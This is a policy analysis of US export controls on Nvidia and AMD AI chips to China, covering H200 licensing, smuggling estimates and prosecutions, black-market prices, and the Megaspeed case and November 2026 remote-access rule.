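A few hundred million dollars is very little for the federal government. The income was also unreliable, because it depended on the US government granting licenses, the Chinese government allowing imports and Nvidia choosing to ship. In November, Nvidia's decision not to ship was enough to cut it off. Anyone who justifies the sales by the revenue has to explain why such a small and uncertain sum should count for much in a decision about security.

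### Beijing's limits on purchases

Huang, Sacks and Lutnick all argue that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. This argument does not depend on the money the sales bring in. The H200 is a better test of it than the H20 was, and the results are mostly discouraging.

Chinese companies seem to want the chips. Nvidia and AMD asked to sell them 3.4 million, more than three times the roughly one million Nvidia chips that legally reached China in 2024. Requests can exaggerate demand, because a buyer that expects the government to cut its order has a reason to ask for too much. Tencent, for example, may never have planned to buy all of its 445,000 H200s, which would have cost about $13 billion at $30,000 each. But even a fraction of 3.4 million would be a lot of chips.

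The Chinese government has been much less willing, and discouraged companies from buying the H20 as soon as Washington cleared it for sale. In November 2025 Kress told investors that sizable orders had "never materialized," blaming geopolitics and growing competition in China, according to *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). Her point about competition deserves some caution because it also supports Nvidia's case for looser export controls.

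With the H200, Beijing moved from discouraging purchases to licensing them case by case. Li found in July that deliveries remained negligible while both governments examined the sales. In November, industry analyst Patrick Moorhead was still blaming Beijing's import restrictions for the low sales, according to Inquisitr.

Both governments therefore ended up licensing the same chips. Washington wanted China to buy enough to stay dependent, and Beijing wanted its companies to buy only what they could not do without. Beijing's limits suggest that it takes the dependence argument seriously, since it would have little reason to restrict purchases of Nvidia chips if it thought they had no effect on the domestic industry. But a policy of making China dependent works only if the Chinese government cooperates, and it can limit purchases if it sees the danger.

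### Whether sales slow Huawei

Nvidia dominated the Chinese market before the restrictions of 2025. In 2024 it supplied an estimated total of about five chips for every one from Huawei. By August 2026, according to the headline of James's article, domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market and the H200 had come too late.

The change in market share does not show that developers prefer Chinese chips. Huawei and its Chinese rivals were almost certain to gain share because Nvidia, their main competitor, legally sold very few AI chips in China between April 2025 and July 2026, apart from any H200s that arrived at the very end. The requests for 3.4 million American chips suggest that many developers do not prefer Chinese ones, as do DeepSeek's tests, in which Huawei's Ascend 910C performed well below Nvidia's H100.

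It does show that Chinese companies can keep working with a mix of domestic chips, older Nvidia stock and rented computing power. Every developer who had to adapt software to a Huawei chip in those months has already done much of the work of switching. Supporters of sales can fairly say that this is the harm they warned of, and that Washington caused some of it by stopping H20 exports in April 2025. Opponents can answer that Beijing would have pushed companies to switch anyway, as it did when the H20 became available again.

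Whether H200 sales take revenue from Huawei depends on whether Huawei could have filled those orders itself. Its output is far below Nvidia's, and export controls on memory and chipmaking tools limit how fast it can expand. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, H200 sales would give Chinese companies computing power that Huawei could not have supplied, and would do little to slow Huawei for the time being.

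The sales might still hurt Huawei in other ways. Huawei can charge high prices while chips are scarce, and more competition would reduce the profit it can spend on research. The effect on Huawei's software may matter more. If the best Chinese developers do their most important work on Nvidia chips, fewer of them will find and fix that software's faults, and Huawei's next chips will be harder to use. Neither effect requires Nvidia to supply most of the market. This is the best argument that partial sales matter, and the pace of sales gives it some support. H200 revenue in China more than doubled in one quarter before Nvidia stopped shipping, so the program may have ended just as it was beginning to work.

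But Beijing can use partial sales for its own purposes. Because it approves imports one at a time, it can let leading companies buy H200s for work that domestic chips do badly, such as training large models, and send the remaining demand to Huawei. Huawei keeps its customers, and Chinese AI companies lose less ground while they wait for Huawei's chips to improve. Beijing can then approve fewer imports as domestic output grows. China would be buying American chips in the years when it needs them most, and would stop depending on them at about the time Washington hoped to use that dependence.

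It is uncertain how far Beijing can carry this out. Companies that run their best models on Nvidia hardware will resist moving, keeping two sets of software is expensive, and officials have to guess which projects need foreign chips. But even an imperfect policy would defeat the American one if it kept Huawei supplied with customers, and Huawei already has more demand than it can meet.

Supply from the American side has been too irregular to build much dependence either. Washington blocked the H20 and then released it, and Nvidia's H200 deliveries lasted only a few months. A company planning a data center needs to be sure of getting more of the same chips, along with spare parts and support, for several years. Each interruption gives it a reason to choose a less capable but steadier supplier. Chinese technology companies were already preparing for damage to their AI plans in November, according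 to Broadband Breakfast, so they still depend on American chips to some extent and can see the risk of doing so.

Some supporters argue instead that Chinese sales pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead. This argument was more persuasive when China provided 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue. In the October quarter, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed chips in China and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share repurchases. It could therefore pay for its research without the Chinese sales. AMD is smaller and might have more use for the money, but its four approved buyers would first have to get its chips through the same import controls.

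## Smuggled chips and whether legal sales reduce them

Smugglers have probably brought far more restricted AI chips into China than Nvidia has sold there under license. Nvidia had sold about 100,000 H200s under license by late October 2026. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025.

Supporters of legal sales say smuggling proves that denial fails, and they expect buyers to give up smuggled chips once they can get legal ones. Supporters of denial blame the smuggling on how little the government has spent on enforcement.

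### How many chips smugglers have moved

In 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or at most a few thousand, would be smuggled into China that year. Its 2025 report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

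For the later estimate, CNAS took smuggling cases from press reports and simulated how many more there might be, varying the number of front companies and the size of their orders. It also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. The weakest assumption is that the known cases are typical of the unknown ones. The listings do little to confirm the estimate, since dealers can easily advertise chips they do not have.

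Smuggled chips range from old A100s to new Blackwells, so Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic. An H200 counts as one, and Epoch AI's figures imply that a B200, a Blackwell chip, counts as about 2.5.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many AI chips were smuggled into China. The first starts from court cases and press investigations, which describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents that reportedly left the legal supply chain. Epoch AI lowered this total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, and got a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, and its median is 700,000. The combined range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

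The detection rate matters most. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and reporters had found about a quarter of the smuggling, but allowed for a range of 10% to 80%. It based the rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, because there is no such research on chips. Two cases account for about 90% of the 282,000 H100-equivalents, and one of them involves Megaspeed, the Singapore chip-rental company. Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips in a 2025 audit but later said it had located "substantially" all of them, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). If Nvidia is right, the known cases come to only about 171,000 H100-equivalents, but the estimate based on dealers would not change.

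*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the highest estimate of the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, measured by the electric power they need. Much of its evidence is private, but some comes from trade statistics. China records where its imports were made, while Taiwan records where its exports are shipped. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports shipping to China, which suggests that most of the servers passed through other countries. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, close to the US price of a Blackwell server.

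This public evidence supports only part of the total. Nanos and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that buys 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the chips would draw 0.44 gigawatts, less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. Even this estimate may be too high for 2026, because the customs category also includes ordinary servers that need no license.

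SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts is also hard to convert into chips. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives up to 1.5 million, which implies 1 kilowatt per chip. At a more realistic 1.4 kilowatts per H100 or 2 kilowatts per Blackwell, 1.5 gigawatts would supply about 1.1 million H100s or 750,000 Blackwells, the latter equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s. The table uses the range of 1.1 to 1.9 million H100 equivalents for SemiAnalysis, and Epoch AI's conversions for CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk.

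| Estimate | Period | Central figure, in H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis (Nanos and colleagues) | Through late 2026 | – | 1.1 to 1.9 million (converted) |

The estimates agree partly because they share assumptions. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its ranges for the number of dealers and their sales largely from CNAS. SemiAnalysis worked separately, and its total covers almost one more year of smuggling.

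Researchers who count only documented chips find very few. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 56 restricted chips in Chinese universities' purchasing records over about six months, and 50 suspicious shipments worth $13.4 million over three years. The documents rarely identify the chips, so C4ADS says its count is almost certainly too low. The prosecutions are much better evidence for a total in the hundreds of thousands, because one case alone involves $2.5 billion of servers.

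### Operation Gatekeeper and the Super Micro case

On December 8, 2025, the day Trump announced H200 sales to China, federal prosecutors in Texas unsealed a case about smuggling the same chip. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going, and received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China to finance the scheme.

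Prosecutors also charged two other men, whose cases were then pending. Benlin Yuan, who ran the US subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, faced up to 20 years in prison on a charge of conspiring to violate ECRA. Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, faced up to 10 years on a charge of conspiring to smuggle goods. Hsu also faced up to 10 years, for selling a chip without a license. The president had just agreed to allow sales of that chip for a 25% fee.

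The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI lists 1,776 chips from this case as probably having reached China. At an illustrative $30,000 each, they would be worth about $53 million, a third of the $160 million. According to prosecutors, federal officers detained some of the goods, and Yuan then helped devise a false story to get them released. Prosecutors did not say how they first learned of the scheme. BIS, Homeland Security and the FBI worked on the case.

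The case involving Super Micro Computer, a US company that builds servers around Nvidia chips, is much larger. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker, Ting-Wei Sun, with conspiring to violate ECRA, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction, claiming to be the final user. Prosecutors say servers worth at least $510 million went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

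Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiring to obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Supermicro itself is not a defendant (Supermicro, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026).

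According to prosecutors, the servers had already gone to China when Super Micro's compliance staff came to audit the buyer's warehouse in August 2025, and the defendants had filled the warehouse with thousands of non-working copies. Surveillance cameras filmed the defendants using some of the same copies to prepare for a Commerce Department inspection. Prosecutors announced no seizure of servers in March.

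Grunewald reports that the buyer was OBON, a Bangkok firm whose servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity. All of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts, so comparing the two figures might have raised suspicion earlier. He finds the same pattern in most of the alleged cases, in which a little-known company orders far more chips than its business could plausibly use and gets them anyway.

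On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a defendant, Shuwei Shao, and said the group had diverted servers partly for Megaspeed and its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Epoch AI had treated Megaspeed and the Super Micro buyer as separate cases. If both cases involve some of the same chips, its list of known cases includes those chips twice.

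### What a smuggled Blackwell costs

The Chinese black-market price of Nvidia's B300 server, which holds eight Blackwell chips, has risen roughly fivefold in a year. It was 4 million yuan around the end of 2025 and more than doubled in the next six months, according to TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026) put the June price at more than 8 million yuan, or $1.1 million, compared with about $400,000 in the United States.

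By early November, the price had reached $2.8 million, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Later that month, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported offers of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) put the price at $3 million in early December, but dealers in Shenzhen said they had none left.

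The last column of the table divides the price per chip by 2.5 to show the price of as much 8-bit computing power as one H200 provides. This assumes the B300 is as fast as the B200 at 8-bit arithmetic.

| Date | B300 server in China | Per chip | Per H200 of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| About December 2025 | about $550,000 | $69,000 | $28,000 |
| June 2026 | about $1.1 million | $138,000 | $55,000 |
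| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million | $350,000 | $140,000 |
| Late November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | $425,000 | $170,000 |
| Early December 2026 | $3 million | $375,000 | $150,000 |

A legal H200 would cost $40,000 if its price were $30,000 and the full duty were passed on to the buyer. When Trump announced the sales, a smuggled Blackwell was a better deal than a legal H200 at that price. Smuggled Blackwells then became scarce, which made the legal chip more competitive. By June the Blackwell was no longer the better deal, and by December it cost nearly four times as much as the H200 for the same amount of computation.

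### When a legal chip replaces a smuggled one

A buyer that can use either chip will compare the legal price plus duty with the smuggled price plus risk. China does not prohibit the resale of export-controlled chips, so a Chinese buyer's risks are mostly commercial, such as fraud, missing warranties and lack of support. Nvidia has said that building data centers from smuggled products is "a losing proposition, both technically and economically" (quoted in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*). Smugglers face prison in the United States and some other countries, and they charge for that risk.

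Suppose a smuggler buys an H200 abroad for $30,000 and needs another $12,000 to pay brokers and make the risk worthwhile, so the chip must sell for at least $42,000. The buyer counts the risk of a defective chip and the lack of support as another $5,000 in cost, so the smuggled H200 effectively costs $47,000. If a legal one costs $40,000, the buyer will choose it. These numbers are invented but not far from real ones. In three cases on Epoch AI's list, smuggled chips sold for about $48,000 to $52,000 each.

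In this example the government could raise the duty to about 36% before the legal chip lost its advantage. At 50%, the rate Huang says Trump first asked for, Nvidia would have to charge $60,000 to keep $30,000, and buyers would go back to the smuggler.

Quantity limits complicate this. Suppose that Chinese companies would buy 80,000 H200s at an effective price of $47,000 and 100,000 at $40,000, and that smugglers can supply as many as buyers want.

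| H200s licensed | Legal purchases | Smuggled purchases | Total reaching China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 80,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

Legal sales can end smuggling and still increase China's computing power. If the US licenses 30,000 chips, each one replaces a smuggled chip, and China gets no more chips than before. If it licenses 100,000, smuggling ends, but China gets 20,000 more chips than before because the legal ones are cheaper.

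The result is worse for licensing if smugglers cannot meet demand. If they can supply only 20,000 chips, licensing another 30,000 raises the total to 50,000 without replacing any smuggled ones, because there are still buyers willing to pay the smugglers' price. The black market in late 2026 looks like this case, with sellers out of stock and prices several times those in the United States. In such a market, most legal chips add to the supply, at least until black-market prices fall to the cost of smuggling.

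Legal H200 sales do little to reduce smuggling when the chip a company wants is still banned. Two and a half legal H200s match one B300 in 8-bit arithmetic and would cost $100,000 with duty, yet dealers were asking $375,000 for a B300. Some of those buyers probably could not get legal H200s, since BIS and Beijing both rationed them. Others had reasons to want a Blackwell chip such as the B300, which handles 4-bit arithmetic, has much faster memory than the H200 and does more work in the same space. For these buyers, only legal Blackwells would replace the smuggled ones.

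Buyers do substitute one chip for another to some extent. Dealers told reporters that when B300s ran out, their customers had to settle for H200s, H100s and even A100s. A company that will accept a smuggled A100 would presumably accept a legal H200.

The H20 provides a rough test of whether legal sales displace smuggling. Washington stopped legal H20 sales in April 2025, and the Financial Times found that smugglers sold about $1 billion of Nvidia chips in China over the next three months, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. When Washington agreed to allow the sales again in July, black-market demand seemed to fall, Epoch AI notes. Both changes fit the displacement idea. But black-market buyers that spring most wanted the B200, which had never been legal and was just becoming widely available, so smuggling would probably have grown even if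 H20 sales had continued.

The H200 licenses have not yet provided a better test because Nvidia has sold only about 100,000 chips under them. Even if each had replaced a smuggled chip, they would have displaced only about a fifth of the 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in 2025. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered everything BIS approved, the total would have been about 970,000 H100-equivalents, twice the 2025 smuggling estimate. That might well have displaced most smuggled Hopper chips, but it would also have given China much more computing power than smugglers did.

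### Taxing a good or banning it

In *The Market for Illegal Goods* (2006), the economists Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Michael Grossman study a similar choice for drugs, between a ban and a tax. A ban raises the price because sellers must cover the cost of hiding and the risk of punishment. A tax can raise the price and reduce consumption by the same amount, but the extra money goes to the government. The state must still punish sellers who evade the tax, but the paper shows that a tax enforced this way can reduce consumption more than a ban.

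A ban gets expensive when buyers are not very sensitive to price, because stricter enforcement then raises the price of smuggled chips proportionally more than it lowers sales, and smugglers as a group take in more money. For example, 1,000 smuggled B300 servers at $550,000 each bring in $550 million. If the price rose to $3 million, smugglers would earn more than that by selling at least 184 servers. They can spend the extra money on getting around the next set of rules.

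The model supports charging for chips in one respect. A duty collects money that buyers would otherwise pay smugglers, and companies that can buy legally have less reason to deal with criminals.

But a ban on chips has an advantage over a ban on drugs, because only a few companies can make an advanced AI chip, while anyone with land and seeds can grow a drug crop. Smugglers have to get every chip from the legal supply chain, so the government can enforce the ban through a handful of chip designers and server makers. However, those companies earn the same from a chip whether or not it is later smuggled, so they have little reason to look closely at a large order unless the law makes them.

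The policies also have different aims. A government that taxes drugs mostly wants its own residents to use less, and the revenue can make up for some of the harm, while the United States wants to limit a rival's total computing power. A fee does that only if it reduces the number of chips China gets, and a Chinese technology company with state support may pay almost any price for the ones it needs most. Chips also last for years, so a sale in 2026 still adds to China's capacity in 2030, whatever the policy is by then.

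Becker, Murphy and Grossman compare taxing and banning the same good, but US policy taxes one chip, the H200, and bans another, the Blackwell. Legal H200 sales therefore compete with only part of the black market, and the more valuable part, the trade in Blackwell chips, stays under a ban.

### Whether the charge encourages smuggling

The Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, argued in 2025 that the 15% charge on H20 sales would be hard to collect and would probably increase smuggling. It also warned that without safeguards, companies could avoid the charge by selling to a middleman who would resell the chips to China. Exporters had used middlemen in a similar way to get Chinese goods into the United States without paying the 2018 tariffs.

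Compared with a free license, a charge can only make smuggling more attractive. In the example above, though, a smuggled chip costs $17,000 more than an untaxed legal one, so the $10,000 duty still leaves the legal chip $7,000 cheaper. If Nvidia absorbs the duty, the buyer's price doesn't change. In *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), however, TechInsights expected Nvidia to be able to raise its prices enough to cover the 25%, because demand exceeded supply. Compared with denial, licensing with a duty should reduce smuggling, if it has any effect. The Tax Policy Center's warning would matter much more at a rate like 50%.

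Smuggling through middlemen is a real problem, but the duty is only a small part of the cause. A dealer who buys a chip for Malaysia and sends it on to China avoids the duty, the quantity limit, the list of permitted buyers and the wait for Beijing's approval. Any of the last three could matter more to a buyer than the $10,000 duty.

Licensing may also help smugglers. An intermediary with an approved role in H200 sales would gain contacts and credibility with suppliers, which it could use to order Blackwells elsewhere. In its press release, the House Foreign Affairs Committee did not name the suspected smuggling fronts in Nvidia's applications or say that any licensed chip had been diverted. Legal H200s could also make smuggled ones harder to detect. Once tens of thousands are in China, finding one there no longer proves that someone broke the law, and investigators have to trace its serial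 number.

### Failed policy or weak enforcement

If smugglers supplied a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025, as Epoch AI's median estimate implies, denial has failed to stop a large flow of chips. Most of the schemes were quite ordinary. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis 2026) found that four federal cases since 2025 followed the same route, using shell companies and false paperwork.

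However, showing that denial failed requires comparing China's chip supply with what it would have been without the controls. Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese companies in 2026, several times what smugglers probably moved in any year. If chips crossed the border easily, competition among smugglers would also keep Chinese prices close to American ones. This may have been roughly true in 2024, since CNAS notes a Financial Times report that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Two years later, a B300 server cost five or six times as much in China as in the United States. By late 2026, the controls were keeping out many chips that Chinese companies wanted to buy.

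The case for blaming weak enforcement starts with BIS's budget, which was $191 million in 2025 for all its work, including licensing. CNAS calculates that BIS's enforcement budget had shrunk in real terms while its duties grew, and that smugglers probably made more than twice that budget in profit from just three reported cases. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for BIS for fiscal 2026, a 64% increase. CNAS thinks stronger enforcement would pay for itself, since each of several cases from 2024 could have led to a penalty of more than $200 million. The 25% duty might have raised up to $800 million by October 2026, four times BIS's 2025 budget, but that money goes to the Treasury and does not fund enforcement.

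Events in 2026 suggest that enforcement affects the market, but not that a lack of money was the main limit on enforcement. 快科技 attributed the rise in prices by June mainly to a US crackdown on indirect shipping routes. In November BIS began to require licenses for several Southeast Asian countries. Nvidia then reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four of them, and Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not ship existing orders, according to Nanos and colleagues. The companies acted because of new rules and their fear of breaking them, so BIS did not need many more inspectors to get this result.

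*Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) reports that smugglers have started looking for servers in Europe. Longer routes cost more and give investigators more chances to detect the smuggling, but controls on a few countries are unlikely to be enough when smugglers can turn to others. Shutting down the Southeast Asian route also stops or delays legitimate customers' orders.

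Adding inspectors would help less if smugglers can deceive them. The Super Micro defendants allegedly prepared thousands of fake servers for inspection, and a warehouse visit shows only what is there that day. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes controlling the earlier steps instead. The government would certify chip distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies, with digital records that are harder to forge than paper ones.

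CNAS recommends that chips be able to prove where they are. In the most common design, a server at a known place sends a chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance = (reply time ÷ 2) × 200 kilometers per millisecond

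If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 4 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 400 kilometers away. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 1,900 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 19 milliseconds. A slow network can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, which may cause false alarms.

The check could have exposed the alleged Super Micro scheme early, because a fake server has no key and could not have replied. BIS could make regular checks a license condition without waiting for Congress, where several bills would require them. The check works only if the key stays secret and enough trusted servers are close to the chips. If a chip goes offline, it sends no reply, so BIS would learn that something may be wrong but not where the chip is. The check also does nothing about the hundreds of thousands of chips already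 in China, and it cannot show who is using a chip over a network.

Location checks would help enforce a policy of denial more than the H200 licenses. If a Blackwell chip is sold to Malaysia, its presence anywhere in China is a violation. A licensed H200 is supposed to be in China, so a check could at best confirm that it is in the approved data center, but the main worry is who uses it and for what.

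The two explanations for the leakage are compatible. Denial reduced China's supply a great deal, but hundreds of thousands of chips still got through, in part because suppliers asked too few questions and BIS had few staff to investigate. Licensing also depends on enforcement, because a quantity limit does little if buyers can get more chips from smugglers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares a deal-making approach to China with strict controls and likewise calls closing the smuggling routes "a prerequisite to a coherent policy" in either case.

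## Chinese firms renting chips abroad: Megaspeed and the November 2026 rule

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without bringing them into China by renting them in a data center in, say, Malaysia, and sending its software and data there over a network. US export rules allowed most of this remote access until November 19, 2026, when a rule restricting it took effect. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a week earlier amid questions about his ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips.

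### How renting differs from buying

BIS decided in January 2009 that the export regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data center in Malaysia could therefore rent Nvidia's best chips to a Chinese developer without a license.

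The same developer would need a license to buy those chips for its own data center in Malaysia, because the license requirement for Chinese companies has covered their foreign subsidiaries since November 2023. BIS restated this on May 31 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the guidance followed questions about whether Chinese companies had acquired Blackwell chips without licenses through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia.

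The table compares renting with a licensed H200 sale.

| | H200 sold to a company in China | Chip rented to a Chinese company abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chip is | China | Outside China |
| Whether Washington can end access | No, it can only stop future shipments | Yes, if the data center's operator cooperates |
| Who can see how much the customer uses | Mostly the customer | The operator |
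| 25% duty | Due when the chip enters the United States for testing | None |
| What the customer keeps | The chip and any models trained on it | Any models trained on it |

The Treasury collects no duty on a chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia, because the chip never enters the United States. Nvidia earns as much from selling a chip to a Malaysian data center as to an American one, so the duty gives Nvidia a reason to prefer customers who rent to Chinese companies over customers in China.

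Renting also let Chinese companies avoid most of the other limits on the H200 sales. They did not need Beijing's permission to import anything, the 50% cap did not apply, and they could use Blackwell chips, which Washington would not license for China.

### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed was one of Nvidia's biggest customers, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). In late November, Nvidia still listed it as an official cloud partner. Megaspeed used to be a Chinese gaming company, according to *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* (Tom's Hardware).

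The size of Megaspeed's purchases is less certain. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia. That sum would buy about 240,000 Blackwell chips at the US price of about $400,000 for an eight-chip server. The real number could be quite different, since the deals may have covered other equipment and Nvidia may not have delivered everything.

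The main allegation against Megaspeed is that some of its chips ended up in China. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case link Megaspeed to diverted servers, while Nvidia says it has located substantially all of the chips that its 2025 audit could not find. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law.

Renting chips to Chinese customers was legal at the time, so having many Chinese customers would not show that Megaspeed broke the law. Shipping the chips to China without a license would have been illegal. Megaspeed's purchases also needed licenses if its ultimate parent was in China after November 2023, even if every chip stayed in Southeast Asia.

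US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that a proposal to put Megaspeed on the Entity List stalled for months although Treasury Secretary Bessent and others pressed for it. Even if accurate, these reports do not prove that the contact caused the pause, because companies' lawyers often speak to regulators and an agency may wait for other reasons, such as a parallel criminal case. In mid-November the Commerce and Justice departments said the Justice Department was now leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed.

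BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List on November 23. It cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), from ChinaTechNews. BIS can make this judgment about risk without proving that Megaspeed diverted anything. Faisal reports that these were the first additions to the list since October 2025.

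Megaspeed now needs a license to buy advanced US technology, and BIS usually refuses such licenses. Shilov (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, suggests that the restriction may not cover weaker chips. The listing does not recover the chips Megaspeed already has. If the reports of a delay are right, Megaspeed had months to buy more chips while officials argued over whether to list it.

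### Huang's return to Nvidia

Huang has returned as Nvidia's chief executive, although news reports from mid-November describe him as its former one. He stepped down on November 12, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, temporarily replaced him, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). Nvidia announced on November 23 that its board had voted unanimously to reinstate him immediately as president, chief executive and a board member. He was still chief executive in early December.

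The board said that, based on input from senior US officials, it was confident his return posed no national security risk. A committee of independent directors is still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. Nvidia is also hiring a chief compliance officer and has kept the committee on national security and export controls it set up during his absence.

Huang now has the authority to resume the H200 shipments that Kress halted while he was away, but the board would supervise him more closely. Nanos and colleagues wrote on December 4 that, even with Huang back, "the status quo is not coming back."

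### Who wrote the November rule

The administration was working on the rule before the scandal, which may have affected the rule's timing or terms but was not the original reason for it. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported in August that officials might show industry a "cut-down AI diffusion rule" as soon as September.

BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Bessent therefore had a large part in restricting Chinese access to chips abroad the same month he said the older chips sold to China needed no further restrictions.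 The two positions are compatible if he considers the H200 safe to sell and is mainly worried about Blackwells.

### The limit on renting to Chinese companies

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center abroad if the exporter knows that the data center will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson counts more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

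The headquarters test works the same way as the 2023 test for buyers. A Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a Singapore subsidiary, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China. The rule also covers indirect access, so it still applies if the Chinese customer rents through a reseller. Data centers and chip exporters must investigate who owns and controls their customers.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. For the H200 and Nvidia's Blackwell B300, that works out as:

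- H200: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 chips
- B300: 12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 = about 222 chips

A data center could rent out up to 757 H200s without a license. For the B300, the limit is 28 servers of eight chips each. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the threshold allows at most a few percent of that number.

The limit is stricter for Blackwells than the TPP figures suggest, because the B300's TPP is based on 4-bit arithmetic. For 8-bit work, 222 B300s provide only as much computing power as about 555 H200s. They also have about half the combined memory bandwidth of 757 H200s, so a customer that wants to stay under the limit may do better with H200s.

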